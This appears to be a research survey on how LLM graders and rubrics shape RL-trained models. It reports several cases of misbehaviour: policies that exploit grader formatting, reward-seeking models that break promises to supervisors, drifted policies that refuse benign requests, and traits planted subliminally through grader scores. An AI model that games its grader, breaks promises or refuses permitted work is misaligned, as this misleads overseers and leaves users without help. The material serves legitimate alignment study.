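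Qwen3-4B, trained only on HotpotQA, made normal progress for about 400 steps. Its measured accuracy on SimpleQA then jumped from about 5% to about 95%. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% for the untrained model. Grading the same answers five more times gave almost identical results, so chance errors do not explain the difference between 31.3% and 6.7%. Su does not explain why the sample's score of 31.3% is so far below the earlier 95%.

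The policy had begun to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and sections of supposed background. To test whether this format raised the grader's marks, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat other models' answers without changing their content. The share marked correct rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. However, GPT-4o may also have corrected some answers, because it is more capable than the small models that wrote them. When a stronger model did the reformatting, the gains grew to between 12 and 17 points, which is consistent with some answers having been corrected.

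Su then replaced the template with a five-line prompt for checking whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference answer. The exploit did not recur in many later runs.

The shorter prompt may not have been responsible, because Su also lowered the grader's temperature from 0.5 to 0, cut its output limit from 10 tokens to 4 and removed a third verdict, "not attempted". Chance could also explain the result, since the old prompt had failed in only one of the 12 runs that used it. If every run had a 1-in-12 chance of finding the exploit, 12 more runs with the old prompt would all miss it 35% of the time. It would take 35 runs without the exploit to bring that probability below 5%, and Su does not say how many runs used the new grader. The new grader also scores the tests, so an exploit that developed more slowly could be mistaken for progress.

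To isolate the prompt's effect, a researcher would have to repeat the HotpotQA run many times with each version, keep the other settings fixed and check the answers independently. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that a longer prompt made graders accept fewer wrong answers, so there is no general reason to expect shorter prompts to be safer.

### The task or the grader's wishes

A policy can exploit a grader without knowing that one exists. For example, training may have reinforced headings because responses with headings received higher rewards. A policy could also learn to work out what its grader rewards and act on that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking policy behaves just like one that follows the developer's intentions when the grader rewards what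 the developer wants.

Their test pulls the two apart. They train two copies of a model on invented articles and other documents. In one set, the grader rewards a certain feature, such as a particular way of writing loops in code, and the developer prefers the opposite. The other set reverses the two preferences. The researchers then measure how often each copy produces the feature:

grader gap = rate when the grader wants the feature − rate when the developer wants it

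A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap near zero, and one that followed the developer's would have a negative gap. Using two opposing authorities also helps rule out the possibility that the documents merely made the feature more familiar.

The researchers ran the test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On coding tasks, the grader gap tended to grow during training, although the trend varied between tests. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer.

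*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports a test of honesty in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty.

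The grader gap also grew, as expected, in models that others had trained to reward-hack. Redwood Research's version of GPT-OSS-120B had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less in a version of Kimi K2.5, which had learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

These results suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow the grader's preferences as well as the task. They don't show how the grader's prompt affects this, because Højmark and colleagues did not train policies under different grader roles or rubrics. But they complicate the search for a better prompt, because a reward-seeking policy might behave well under a revised rubric because of what it predicts the grader will reward, and behave differently where it predicts no grading.

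### Requiring evidence

The regrading test by Wang and colleagues suggests that a demand for evidence can remove false credit from finished answers, but they trained no policy with the new prompt. *MetaRubric* did train with evidence checks. For each criterion, its grader gives separate scores from 0 to 1 for whether the answer satisfies the requirement, contains the required content and has support for it. The lowest of the three becomes the credit:

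credit = min( satisfaction, coverage, support )

An answer that scores 0.9 for satisfaction but 0 for coverage therefore earns nothing. The method also lowers the reward if any part of the answer makes unsupported claims, and it changes the rubric's wording and weights during training. As a further check, a small model answers factual questions using only the policy's answer.

The table shows results for 4-billion-parameter policies on difficult HealthBench questions and on MMOral-OPG, a test about dental X-rays. The fourth and fifth rows are calculated from the reported losses.

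| Training | HealthBench-Hard | MMOral-OPG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Full method | 13.02 | 26.35 |
| Without evidence checks | 11.80 | 23.76 |
| With wording and weights frozen | 9.85 | 21.95 |
| Final rubric used from the start | 9.04 | 21.78 |

Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.22 points on one test and 2.59 on the other, so the checks seem to help as part of the full method. But when the researchers kept the checks and froze the rubric, the policy did worse than with ordinary GRPO, so the checks alone may not be enough. Each figure comes from a single run, and differences of about a point could be chance.

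### Leaving out criteria at random

A fixed rubric gives a policy the same targets at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead removes a random share of the criteria from the reward each time. All answers in a group share the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the grader.

Dropout keeps the average signal but makes it noisier for answers that rely on one criterion. Define an answer's lead on a criterion as the points it earns there minus the group's average. If each criterion is dropped independently with probability f, then, before GRPO rescales the rewards,

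average total lead = (1 − f) × full total lead

variance = f × (1 − f) × ( sum of the squared leads )

Suppose one answer leads by 5 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of five. With f = 0.5, both have an average lead of 2.5, but the standard deviation is 2.5 for the first and 1.1 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this greater variation slows the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion, but they don't treat this explanation as established. The lead would vary just as much for an answer whose one strength is a vital piece of advice.

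They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and tracked progress on tests from outside the training data with a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the stronger grader's scores for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
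| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Across three model sizes and both subjects, dropout raised the late score in 11 of 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter policy improved most on criteria about a patient's particular circumstances, so the noise added by dropout did not stop it from learning more substantive requirements.

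Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. On the science test, the policy's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have kept the score at 67.5, about 10 points above the late average with dropout. That gap slightly overstates the benefit of stopping, because the same test was used both to find the peak and to measure the score there. Still, a developer who can run occasional checks with a stronger grader may gain more from stopping near the peak than from dropout.

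Removing too many criteria also does harm. Dropping 60% of them lowered the late medical score by 0.5 points. Giving more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differed lowered the score to 27.0, perhaps because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

Dropping criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises that to 50%, and this version scored higher than independent dropout in both subjects at every model size.

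### Revising the grader during training

A developer can also change the grader's instructions as the policy changes. In *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) introduced Meta Policy Optimization, in which a second model rewrites the grader's prompt during training. They report that this method matched or outperformed carefully hand-written prompts on tasks from essay writing to mathematical reasoning. This suggests that automatic revision can save work, but it is weaker evidence that revision prevents exploitation, because a policy may have exploited the hand-written prompts too.

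*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more directly. The main reward came from a preference model, not a prompted grader. Periodically, a language model read the policy's recent answers and wrote penalties for bad habits that the preference model seemed to reward. Another grader applied these penalties to every answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the preference model alone eventually lowered scores on outside tests. Adding the penalties allowed longer training and gave better final results.

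Without the penalties, the habits spread to most answers and even into the policy's reasoning, which the preference model did not explicitly score. The penalties still helped after Baldo and colleagues retrained the preference model on the habits they had found, so teaching the grader about known exploits apparently did not fully replace looking for new ones.

MetaRubric tested whether its final rubric works on its own by training a new policy with it from the start and making no further changes. This recovered only 5.0% of the full method's gain over the untrained model on HealthBench-Hard and 20.7% on MMOral-OPG. On both benchmarks, the policy did worse than one trained on the original rubric with ordinary GRPO. The researchers suggest that each revision helps because it addresses the errors the policy is making at that stage. If so, developers can't expect the same benefit from reusing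 the final rubric in a new training run.

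## Do rubric edits that pass validation change the trained model?

Revising a rubric can close a loophole, but the new wording may also change verdicts that the developer wanted to keep. Developers usually check for this by running the grader on a benchmark of answer pairs that people have already compared. If the grader still agrees with people as often as before, they adopt the new rubric, often for different kinds of questions from those in the benchmark.

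Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, showed that this check can miss large changes. They call the failure rubric-induced preference drift. It occurs when a new rubric keeps the grader's agreement with people on the benchmark within a small tolerance of its previous level, but lowers that agreement by more than a set margin in another domain, called the target. The grader model and the answers stay the same, so the drop comes from the rubric.

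### Stable on the benchmark, worse on the target

Qwen3-14B graded by choosing the better of two answers. For helpfulness, the benchmark was UltraFeedback, and the targets were real-world questions and creative writing from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For harmlessness, the researchers combined three collections of safety comparisons in two ways. Each test used 1,000 pairs per domain.

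The table shows the grader's percent agreement with the reference labels. The "tuned" rubric was rewritten using only the benchmark. Ding and colleagues selected the "drifting" rubric because it passed validation on the benchmark and did the most damage on the target.

| Benchmark / target | Benchmark, original | Benchmark, drifting | Target, original | Target, tuned | Target, drifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
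| UltraFeedback / real-world questions | 72.8 | 73.2 | 61.9 | 60.4 | 52.4 |
| UltraFeedback / creative writing | 72.8 | 72.1 | 59.1 | 58.2 | 54.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF / RMB | 68.6 | 70.6 | 82.6 | 85.0 | 54.7 |
| Anthropic / PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4 | 69.1 | 69.8 | 65.1 | 62.7 |

The drifting rubrics lowered agreement on the target by up to 9.5 points for helpfulness and 27.9 for harmlessness. On RMB, the grader went from fairly reliable to little better than the 50% expected from guessing, while its benchmark result improved.

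Ordinary refinement seems much less dangerous. On real-world questions, four other ways of rewriting the rubric left target agreement between 56.5% and 60.4%, with benchmark agreement close to the original. But the researchers say they applied the same selection rule to every method, a rule that favours the rubric with the lowest target agreement among those that pass. The tuned rubric, which is the closest to what a well-meaning developer would produce, lowered target agreement by 1.5, 0.9 and 4.7 points in three settings and raised it by 2.4 points in the fourth. A change of 1.5 points is 15 comparisons in 1,000 and could be chance.

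The drifting rubrics look reasonable. Under the one for real-world questions, the grader penalizes unrequested information and picks the shorter of two nearly equal answers. Under one of the harmlessness rubrics, it treats refusal as the safer response to a harmful request and ignores ethical warnings. In blind comparisons, human reviewers and two language models tended to prefer the new rubrics to the originals, so careful reading might not have revealed the problem.

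One test question was "Do you cheat when playing games?" The first answer said no and explained that cheating is unfair to other players, and the second only said no. The reference label marked the first as better, and the grader also chose it under the original rubric. Under the new rubric, the grader chose the second because that answer engaged less with the question.

Some of these changes are matters of taste, and a developer who wanted shorter answers might welcome them. Rubrics can also cause drift without favoring brevity. Ding and colleagues report a strong effect from one randomly generated helpfulness rubric that rewarded depth and additional context.

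### Training on the drifted labels

To test whether rubric drift affects the trained policy, Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-14B relabel 20,000 existing answer pairs per domain, once with the original rubric and once with the drifted one. They then trained separate policies on each set of labels with DPO. The policies had about 2 or 8 billion parameters, and for harmlessness they used versions without built-in safety training.

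Each policy wrote four answers to each of 1,000 new prompts per domain, and a reward model picked the best. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the two policies' chosen answers. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter policy trained on drifted labels beat the one trained on the original rubric's labels. The helpfulness column uses real-world questions as the target, and the harmlessness column uses PKU-SafeRLHF.

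| Training pairs | Test prompts | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Benchmark | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Target | Target | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Both | Benchmark | 39.7% | 23.9% |
| Both | Target | 43.0% | 34.1% |

The policy trained on drifted labels lost in all eight comparisons. With 1,000 prompts, the sampling error is about 1.6 points, so the choice of prompts can't explain the results. But the researchers report no repeated training runs.

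The first row is the most surprising, because those policies trained only on benchmark pairs, where both rubrics agreed with people about equally often. But two rubrics that are each right on 73% of pairs could still disagree with each other on as many as 54%. A policy trained with DPO learns little from scattered errors, but if a rubric's errors mostly favour the shorter answer, the policy learns to write shorter answers.

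In a case study, a policy trained on the drifted helpfulness labels gave one-token answers even when a brief explanation would have been more useful. Another, trained on the drifted harmlessness labels, refused benign requests or replied to them very briefly. Ding and colleagues do not report how often either happened.

DeepSeek-V3 judged helpfulness using instructions that matched the original rubric almost word for word, so the comparison applied the standard that one of the policies had been trained on. The win rates are therefore stronger evidence that the policies learned the rubric's preferences than that their answers got worse. Independent reward models reduce this concern because they also rated the policies trained on the original labels higher, with the drifted policies winning only about 40% of comparisons on target prompts. The drifted policies were often no better than the models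 before DPO.

The harmlessness test used instructions that differed from both rubrics. These instructions told the judge to value following harmless requests, which would count against needless refusals.

DeepSeek-V3 had also rewritten the rubrics, and no humans judged the policies' answers. The researchers did not train policies with the tuned rubrics or on the RMB setting, where agreement fell by 27.9 points. The experiment therefore shows that a deliberately selected rubric can pass validation and change a small policy, but not that ordinary refinement does the same.

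### Examples, voting and wider validation

Ding and colleagues tried three remedies on the grader: adding two or four correctly judged examples to the prompt, taking a majority vote of three grader models, and requiring the rubric to pass on a second benchmark. The table shows how many points of target agreement the grader still lost with each, compared with Qwen3-14B under the original rubric.

| Target | No remedy | Examples | Voting | Second benchmark |
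|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world questions | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| RMB | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

Voting among the three graders did little because they all used the same rubric and tended to drift in the same direction. The second benchmark helped more, but not on RMB, where the drifting rubric agreed with that benchmark's labels more often than the original rubric did (89.2% against 86.9%). This was a hard test because the researchers reselected rubrics from the same pool under the stricter rule.

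A more direct check would be to label a sample of the training pairs with both rubrics and read the pairs whose verdicts changed. This needs no human labels at first. Some changes are unavoidable, since even equivalent rewording changed a few percent of verdicts in the study by Weng and colleagues, so the direction of the changes matters more than their number. If most of them favour shorter answers or refusals, the developer can see the drift before training on it.

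### Validation on the policy's own answers

Validation can be more informative when it uses answers from the policy in training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and used the same model as the grader. Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model, stood in for a human expert. For each candidate rubric, the researchers measured how closely the grader's advantages, which GRPO trains on, matched the expert's on the policy's own stories. Rubrics with a closer match at the start usually produced better policies.

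Training directly on the expert's scores raised the policy's score by 39 points. The weaker grader recovered 8% of that gain (about 3 points) with the expert's general grading prompt and up to 35% (about 14 points) with rubrics. The rubric runs also combined several prompts and averaged repeated grades, so the rubric's wording may not account for the whole difference. Later revisions of the rubric added little. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was both policy and grader on the task of planning AI safety experiments, rubrics recovered about 35% of the possible gain and the general prompt recovered 39%.

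Some prompts with worked examples initially matched the expert well, but training against them began to lower the expert's score sooner than training against rubrics did. In their comparison of true-or-false verdicts with ratings, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that graders that scored fixed answers more accurately did not always train a better policy.

### Changing the grader and keeping the rubric

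A developer can also accidentally change the standard by replacing the grader model. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with five graders that used the same rubrics and instructions. The table shows HealthBench scores out of 100, first with GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator and then, where available, with GLM-5.3-Flash, which had no part in training. The last column gives the average answer length on a subset of questions, with answers limited to 1,024 tokens.

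| Training grader | GPT-4o-mini's score | GLM-5.3-Flash's score | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | – | 1,610 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 29.6 | 28.5 | 3,016 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.9 | 29.0 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.2 | – | 4,742 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 | 4,260 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 | 3,869 |

For comparison, the developer-tuned version of Qwen3-4B scored 30.7 without this rubric training. Rubric training therefore did better or worse than an existing model depending on the grader. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as grader lost its narrow lead when another model evaluated it, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini had been biased towards a policy trained on its own grades.

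On GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, policies trained on scientific questions scored from 34.5% to 40.6%. When the researchers tested one policy per grader with the answer options in ten different orders, the range narrowed to 36.1% to 38.4%, and the untrained model scored 37.0%. The evidence that the grader has an effect is much weaker on this test.

The rubric effect in the study by Ding and colleagues is hard to compare with this one because win rates and HealthBench scores are different units. But their results do allow the effect of the rubric to be compared with the effect of the grader model within one study. Under the original rubric, three grader models differed by 2.4 points in agreement on real-world questions and by 9.5 points on RMB. Switching to the drifting rubric lowered the same graders' agreement by 5.2 to 9.5 points on real-world questions and by 18.8 to 27.9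 points on RMB. The rubric affected agreement more than the choice of grader did, although the researchers had selected the rubric to do harm and had not selected the graders that way.

### Graders that reward length

Training made the policy's answers longer with every grader for which Liu and colleagues report answer lengths. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, 97% of answers reached the 1,024-token limit. Under that limit the policy scored 20.8, below the untrained model's 26.6 on the same subset, even though it had done well when longer answers were allowed. For the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, adding a length penalty to the reward cut the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and raised the score under the limit from 29.6 to 31.4.

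Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) also found in *QUBRIC* that a grader can reward length even when its prompt describes length as irrelevant to scoring. Their method rewrites vague questions together with their rubrics, so that each criterion contains the facts needed to check it. They trained a 32-billion-parameter policy with each of three graders in turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewarded longer responses, so more outputs from the policy it graded hit the token limit.

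The three policies were otherwise similar. On ArenaHard's difficult prompts, they scored 70.4 when trained with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader, 71.2 with Qwen3-235B and 71.9 with the much smaller Qwen3-32B, compared with 68.6 before reinforcement learning. The graders differed in leniency. In 100 judgments that people checked, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly accepted 1 and wrongly rejected 18, while Qwen3-235B wrongly accepted 16 and wrongly rejected 1. Despite these opposite errors, the two policies scored less than a point apart, perhaps because much of the leniency applied equally to all answers to a question and GRPO cancelled it.

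The form of the rubrics may explain why the grader mattered less here than in *Judging the Judges*. The QUBRIC graders checked one specific criterion at a time, while Liu and colleagues had the grader combine the criteria into an overall score without set weights, which left more to its judgment. The policies and tests also differed, which could also explain the result.

In QUBRIC, changing the criteria had a larger effect than changing the grader. Zhang and colleagues normally wrote criteria by comparing a stronger model's answer with the policy's. When they used only the stronger model's answer, the score on difficult prompts fell from 76.5 to 71.1. This 5.4-point drop is only roughly comparable to the 1.5-point range between graders, because a different model evaluated the criteria experiment.

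### Combining two graders

If graders have different weaknesses, a developer might average their scores. In *Judging the Judges*, training on a plain average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores produced a policy that scored 30.7, between the results of the policies trained with each grader alone. Liu and colleagues then tried two refinements.

The first gives more weight to a confident grader. Instead of reading only the rating a grader outputs, the code reads the probability it assigned to each rating from 1 to 5. It calculates the expected rating E and the variance, and then

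confidence c = 1 / ( 1 + variance )

reward = ( c₁E₁ + c₂E₂ ) / ( 5 × ( c₁ + c₂ ) )

Suppose one grader is certain of a 4 and the other is split evenly between 1 and 5. The second has an expected rating of 3, a variance of 4 and a confidence of 0.2. The combined rating is 3.83, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

The second refinement filters out answers on which the two ratings disagree. On the medical questions, if the ratings differ by more than 1.2 points on the five-point scale, the code replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the unfiltered answers in its group, which makes the answer's advantage zero.

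| Graders | Combination | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 30.7 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average, disagreements filtered | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence weighting | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence weighting, disagreements filtered | 36.4 |

The best combination beat the best single grader by 2.5 points and also scored highest with the independent evaluator, at 35.5 against 33.2. The improvement on GPQA Diamond was not statistically significant.

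The results depend heavily on the filter's threshold. In a validation test with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, the policy scored 36.5 when the threshold was 30% of the rating range, but 23.5 at 25%, which is worse than with no training. The researchers think the stricter filter removed too much of the signal. The gap could also mean that results vary a lot between training runs. The HealthBench intervals account only for the choice of test questions, so some of the 4.3-point range between single graders may also come from variation between runs.

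The disagreements were also one-sided. In later runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the answers that were filtered out. One question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to say they should not, but the answer argued that overriding her could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Filtering out that answer keeps training from rewarding it, but also from discouraging it, as training with DeepSeek alone might have done.

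### Lenient and strict feedback on legal answers

In one legal study, lenient feedback gave results that carried over better to another grader than strict feedback did. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, improved the prompts that four models used to answer Swiss law exam questions. The models' weights did not change. Over six rounds, each model rewrote its own prompt in response to weak answers and a grader's comments on them. The grader was either Qwen3-32B, which is lenient, or DeepSeek-V3, which is strict.

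Prompts developed with the lenient grader gained 3.5 to 12.1 points when the strict grader scored the answers, while prompts developed with the strict grader gained 1.0 to 5.8 points when the lenient grader scored them. These ranges are not directly comparable because the strict grader's lower starting scores left more room for gains. The table therefore compares both kinds of prompt using the same grader to score the answers.

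| Answering model | Strict evaluator, lenient feedback | Strict evaluator, strict feedback | Lenient evaluator, lenient feedback | Lenient evaluator, strict feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | +7.2 | +3.4 | +5.5 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.5 | +2.8 | +4.2 | +1.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.9 | +4.7 | +6.5 | +3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | +12.1 | +6.0 | +6.7 | +5.8 |

Lenient feedback won seven of the eight comparisons, including three of the four in which the strict grader evaluated the answers. Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to lenient feedback producing prompts with flexible outlines that suited many questions, while strict feedback produced prompts with prohibitions and details from particular cases, such as a warning not to confuse certain articles of the criminal code.

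The higher scores may not reflect better legal answers. The researchers reviewed the ten answers that had improved most and found them more detailed and legally plausible, but all ten were longer. They tested only two graders, which differ in more than leniency, and followed only one sequence of revisions for each combination.

The result may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where a policy usually learns from scores rather than written comments. A lenient grader's comments can be useful even when its tied scores provide no training signal for GRPO. Both graders worked from identical instructions, so the leniency came from the models. The study doesn't show what would happen if a developer gave one grader a lenient persona.

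## Can a persona in the reward reach the trained model?

Lenient and strict roles affect training by changing which answers a grader accepts or prefers. Sometimes a developer also wants the reward to teach a personality. The policy may then pick up unintended habits and show them in conversations where nobody selected that personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes this happening in a commercial product.

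### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4. They were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

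The personality's system prompt, the standing instructions the policy receives before the conversation, explains part of this. It describes a playful, wise mentor who undercuts pretension through language. The published parts do not mention creatures. OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit because it grew from one model to the next.

To find the source, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Comparing answers to the same task is the right test, since methods such as GRPO learn only from score differences within a group of such answers. OpenAI does not say how many datasets it audited or how large the difference in scores was.

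The comparison also doesn't show that the words themselves earned the extra reward. A playful answer is more likely to mention a goblin, so a reward for playfulness could favour such answers even if the word had no effect on the score. Scoring the same answers with "goblin" replaced by a neutral word would test whether the word itself matters. In either case, the policy could learn to use the word, because standard GRPO reinforces every token of a high-scoring answer.

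OpenAI calls the source a "reward signal" and does not say what form it took. It could have been a language model with a grading prompt, a preference model trained on comparisons, or something else. The case is evidence that a reward for a persona can change a widely used model, but the wording of a grader's prompt may have played no part in it.

### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature words became more common in training samples with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

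One possible reason is how language models choose words. A model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding 0.7 to a rare word's score roughly doubles its probability in any context. If training raised the score of "goblin" by that much everywhere, its rate might rise from 1 in 100 responses to 2 in 100 with the prompt, and from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 without it. Both rates double, but the second change is much harder to notice.

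OpenAI also proposes a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain creature words, so the policy writes these words more often during training. Developers then reuse some of its outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. This makes the next model even more likely to use the words.

Two findings support this account. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and a further search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics. GPT-5.5 also used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did outside the Nerdy personality, although it never launched with that personality. But OpenAI reports no training run that kept the reward and removed the reused outputs, so it is unclear how much of the spread depended on that reuse.

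OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Retiring the personality reduced creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking because they were most common in that personality's answers. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. The instruction suppresses the habit without changing the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove it.

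### Traits that stay tied to a prompt

Some traits spread much less. Training a model on insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) did this training under a system prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. The trained models did not show this malice under ordinary prompts, but it returned easily when the prompt said "You are evil", and to some degree even when it said "You write secure code". The trait was still in the model, but it depended much more on the prompt than the goblins did.

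*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) similarly found that a model's personality scores depended on a single invented word. The model scored low on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy without the word, and near the top of the scale on all three when the system prompt included it.

The difference may arise because a prompt about an evil assistant accounts for the bad behaviour, so training changes the model's behaviour less in other contexts. The Nerdy prompt does not account for mentions of goblins in the same way. OpenAI's reuse of outputs may also have spread the creature words beyond their original context.

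Rewarded traits can also generalize in useful ways. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) used GRPO to reward GPT-OSS-20B for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model improved in domains left out of training and on separate alignment benchmarks, replicating an earlier OpenAI result. The effects were much weaker in the other models tested. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

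### A grader that loves elephants

Creature words are easy to find by searching, but Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a grader can pass on a preference through text that never mentions it. Earlier experiments had found that a model trained on number sequences from another model can acquire that model's favourite animal, an effect called subliminal learning. In Kim and Choi's test, the policy never saw the grader's text and learned only from its own outputs and one score for each.

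The policies were Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They wrote lists of invented syllables or of numbers such as 4.72, and software rejected lists that contained the animals' names. The grader was a copy of the same base model with a preference for one animal. In half of the settings, the preference came from a system prompt that began "You love elephants." In the other half, it came from fine-tuning. The grader wrote no verdict. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that it assigned to the list:

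reward = log P_grader( list | request )

Training used GRPO with groups of eight lists and lasted 80 steps. Combining the two policies, two kinds of preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals gave 48 settings. Two of these settings were excluded because the untrained policy wrote too few valid lists.

A policy's taste in animals can drift during training for reasons unrelated to the grader's favourite. Kim and Choi therefore trained policies in pairs. Both members of a pair started from the same weights and used the same requests, but one had a grader that preferred elephants, say, and the other had a grader that preferred tigers. On 40 held-out items about favourite animals, the researchers calculated B, the average of log P(elephant) − log P(tiger). The effect of the grader's preference is then

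S = ½ × [ change in B with the elephant grader − change in B with the tiger grader ]

S can be positive even when both policies move away from the first animal. In one setting with sloths and lemurs, B fell by 0.59 under the sloth grader and 0.77 under the lemur grader, so both policies came to favour lemurs more. S was +0.09 because the policy trained with the sloth grader shifted less.

In 17 of the 46 usable settings, S differed significantly from zero after correction for multiple tests, always in the direction of the grader's preference. An 18th narrowly missed the 5% threshold. A system prompt worked about as often as fine-tuning (9 of 23 settings against 8 of 23). Six of the 17 settings used only numbers. Each setting had 8 to 28 pairs of runs, so some of the others may have effects too small to detect.

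The effects were small. S averaged 0.035 in the 18 strongest settings, so the ratio of the two names' probabilities differed by a factor of about 1.07 between paired policies. If one policy gave the names equal probability, the other would give the first 51.7% and the second 48.3%. Averages over only significant results tend to be too high. Across all 46 settings, S averaged about 0.016, a factor of 1.03.

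### From the grader's scores to the policy's answers

Kim and Choi divide the route into four stages, any of which can fail:

- **Emission:** the grader's animal changes how it scores the lists. This happened in 45 of the 46 settings. Graders favoured syllables that shared letters with their animal's name, and they favoured larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal.
- **Absorption:** the favoured lists are ones whose reinforcement also shifts the policy's taste towards that animal.
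- **Transfer:** the small shifts add up over training, although the policy and its lists keep changing.
- **Behaviour:** the shift reaches the answers that the policy actually gives.

The first two stages fit into one formula. For the first training step,

change in S ≈ learning rate × sum of ( d × k ) over all lists

Here d is half the difference between the two graders' advantages for a list. If the elephant grader gives a list an advantage of 0.6 and the tiger grader gives it 0.4, d is 0.1. The term k measures how much more probable the list becomes when the policy's weights move towards preferring elephants. Reinforcing a list with positive k slightly increases the policy's preference for elephants, while reinforcing one with negative k shifts it towards tigers. The elephant grader can therefore push the policy away from elephants if it reinforces lists with negative k.

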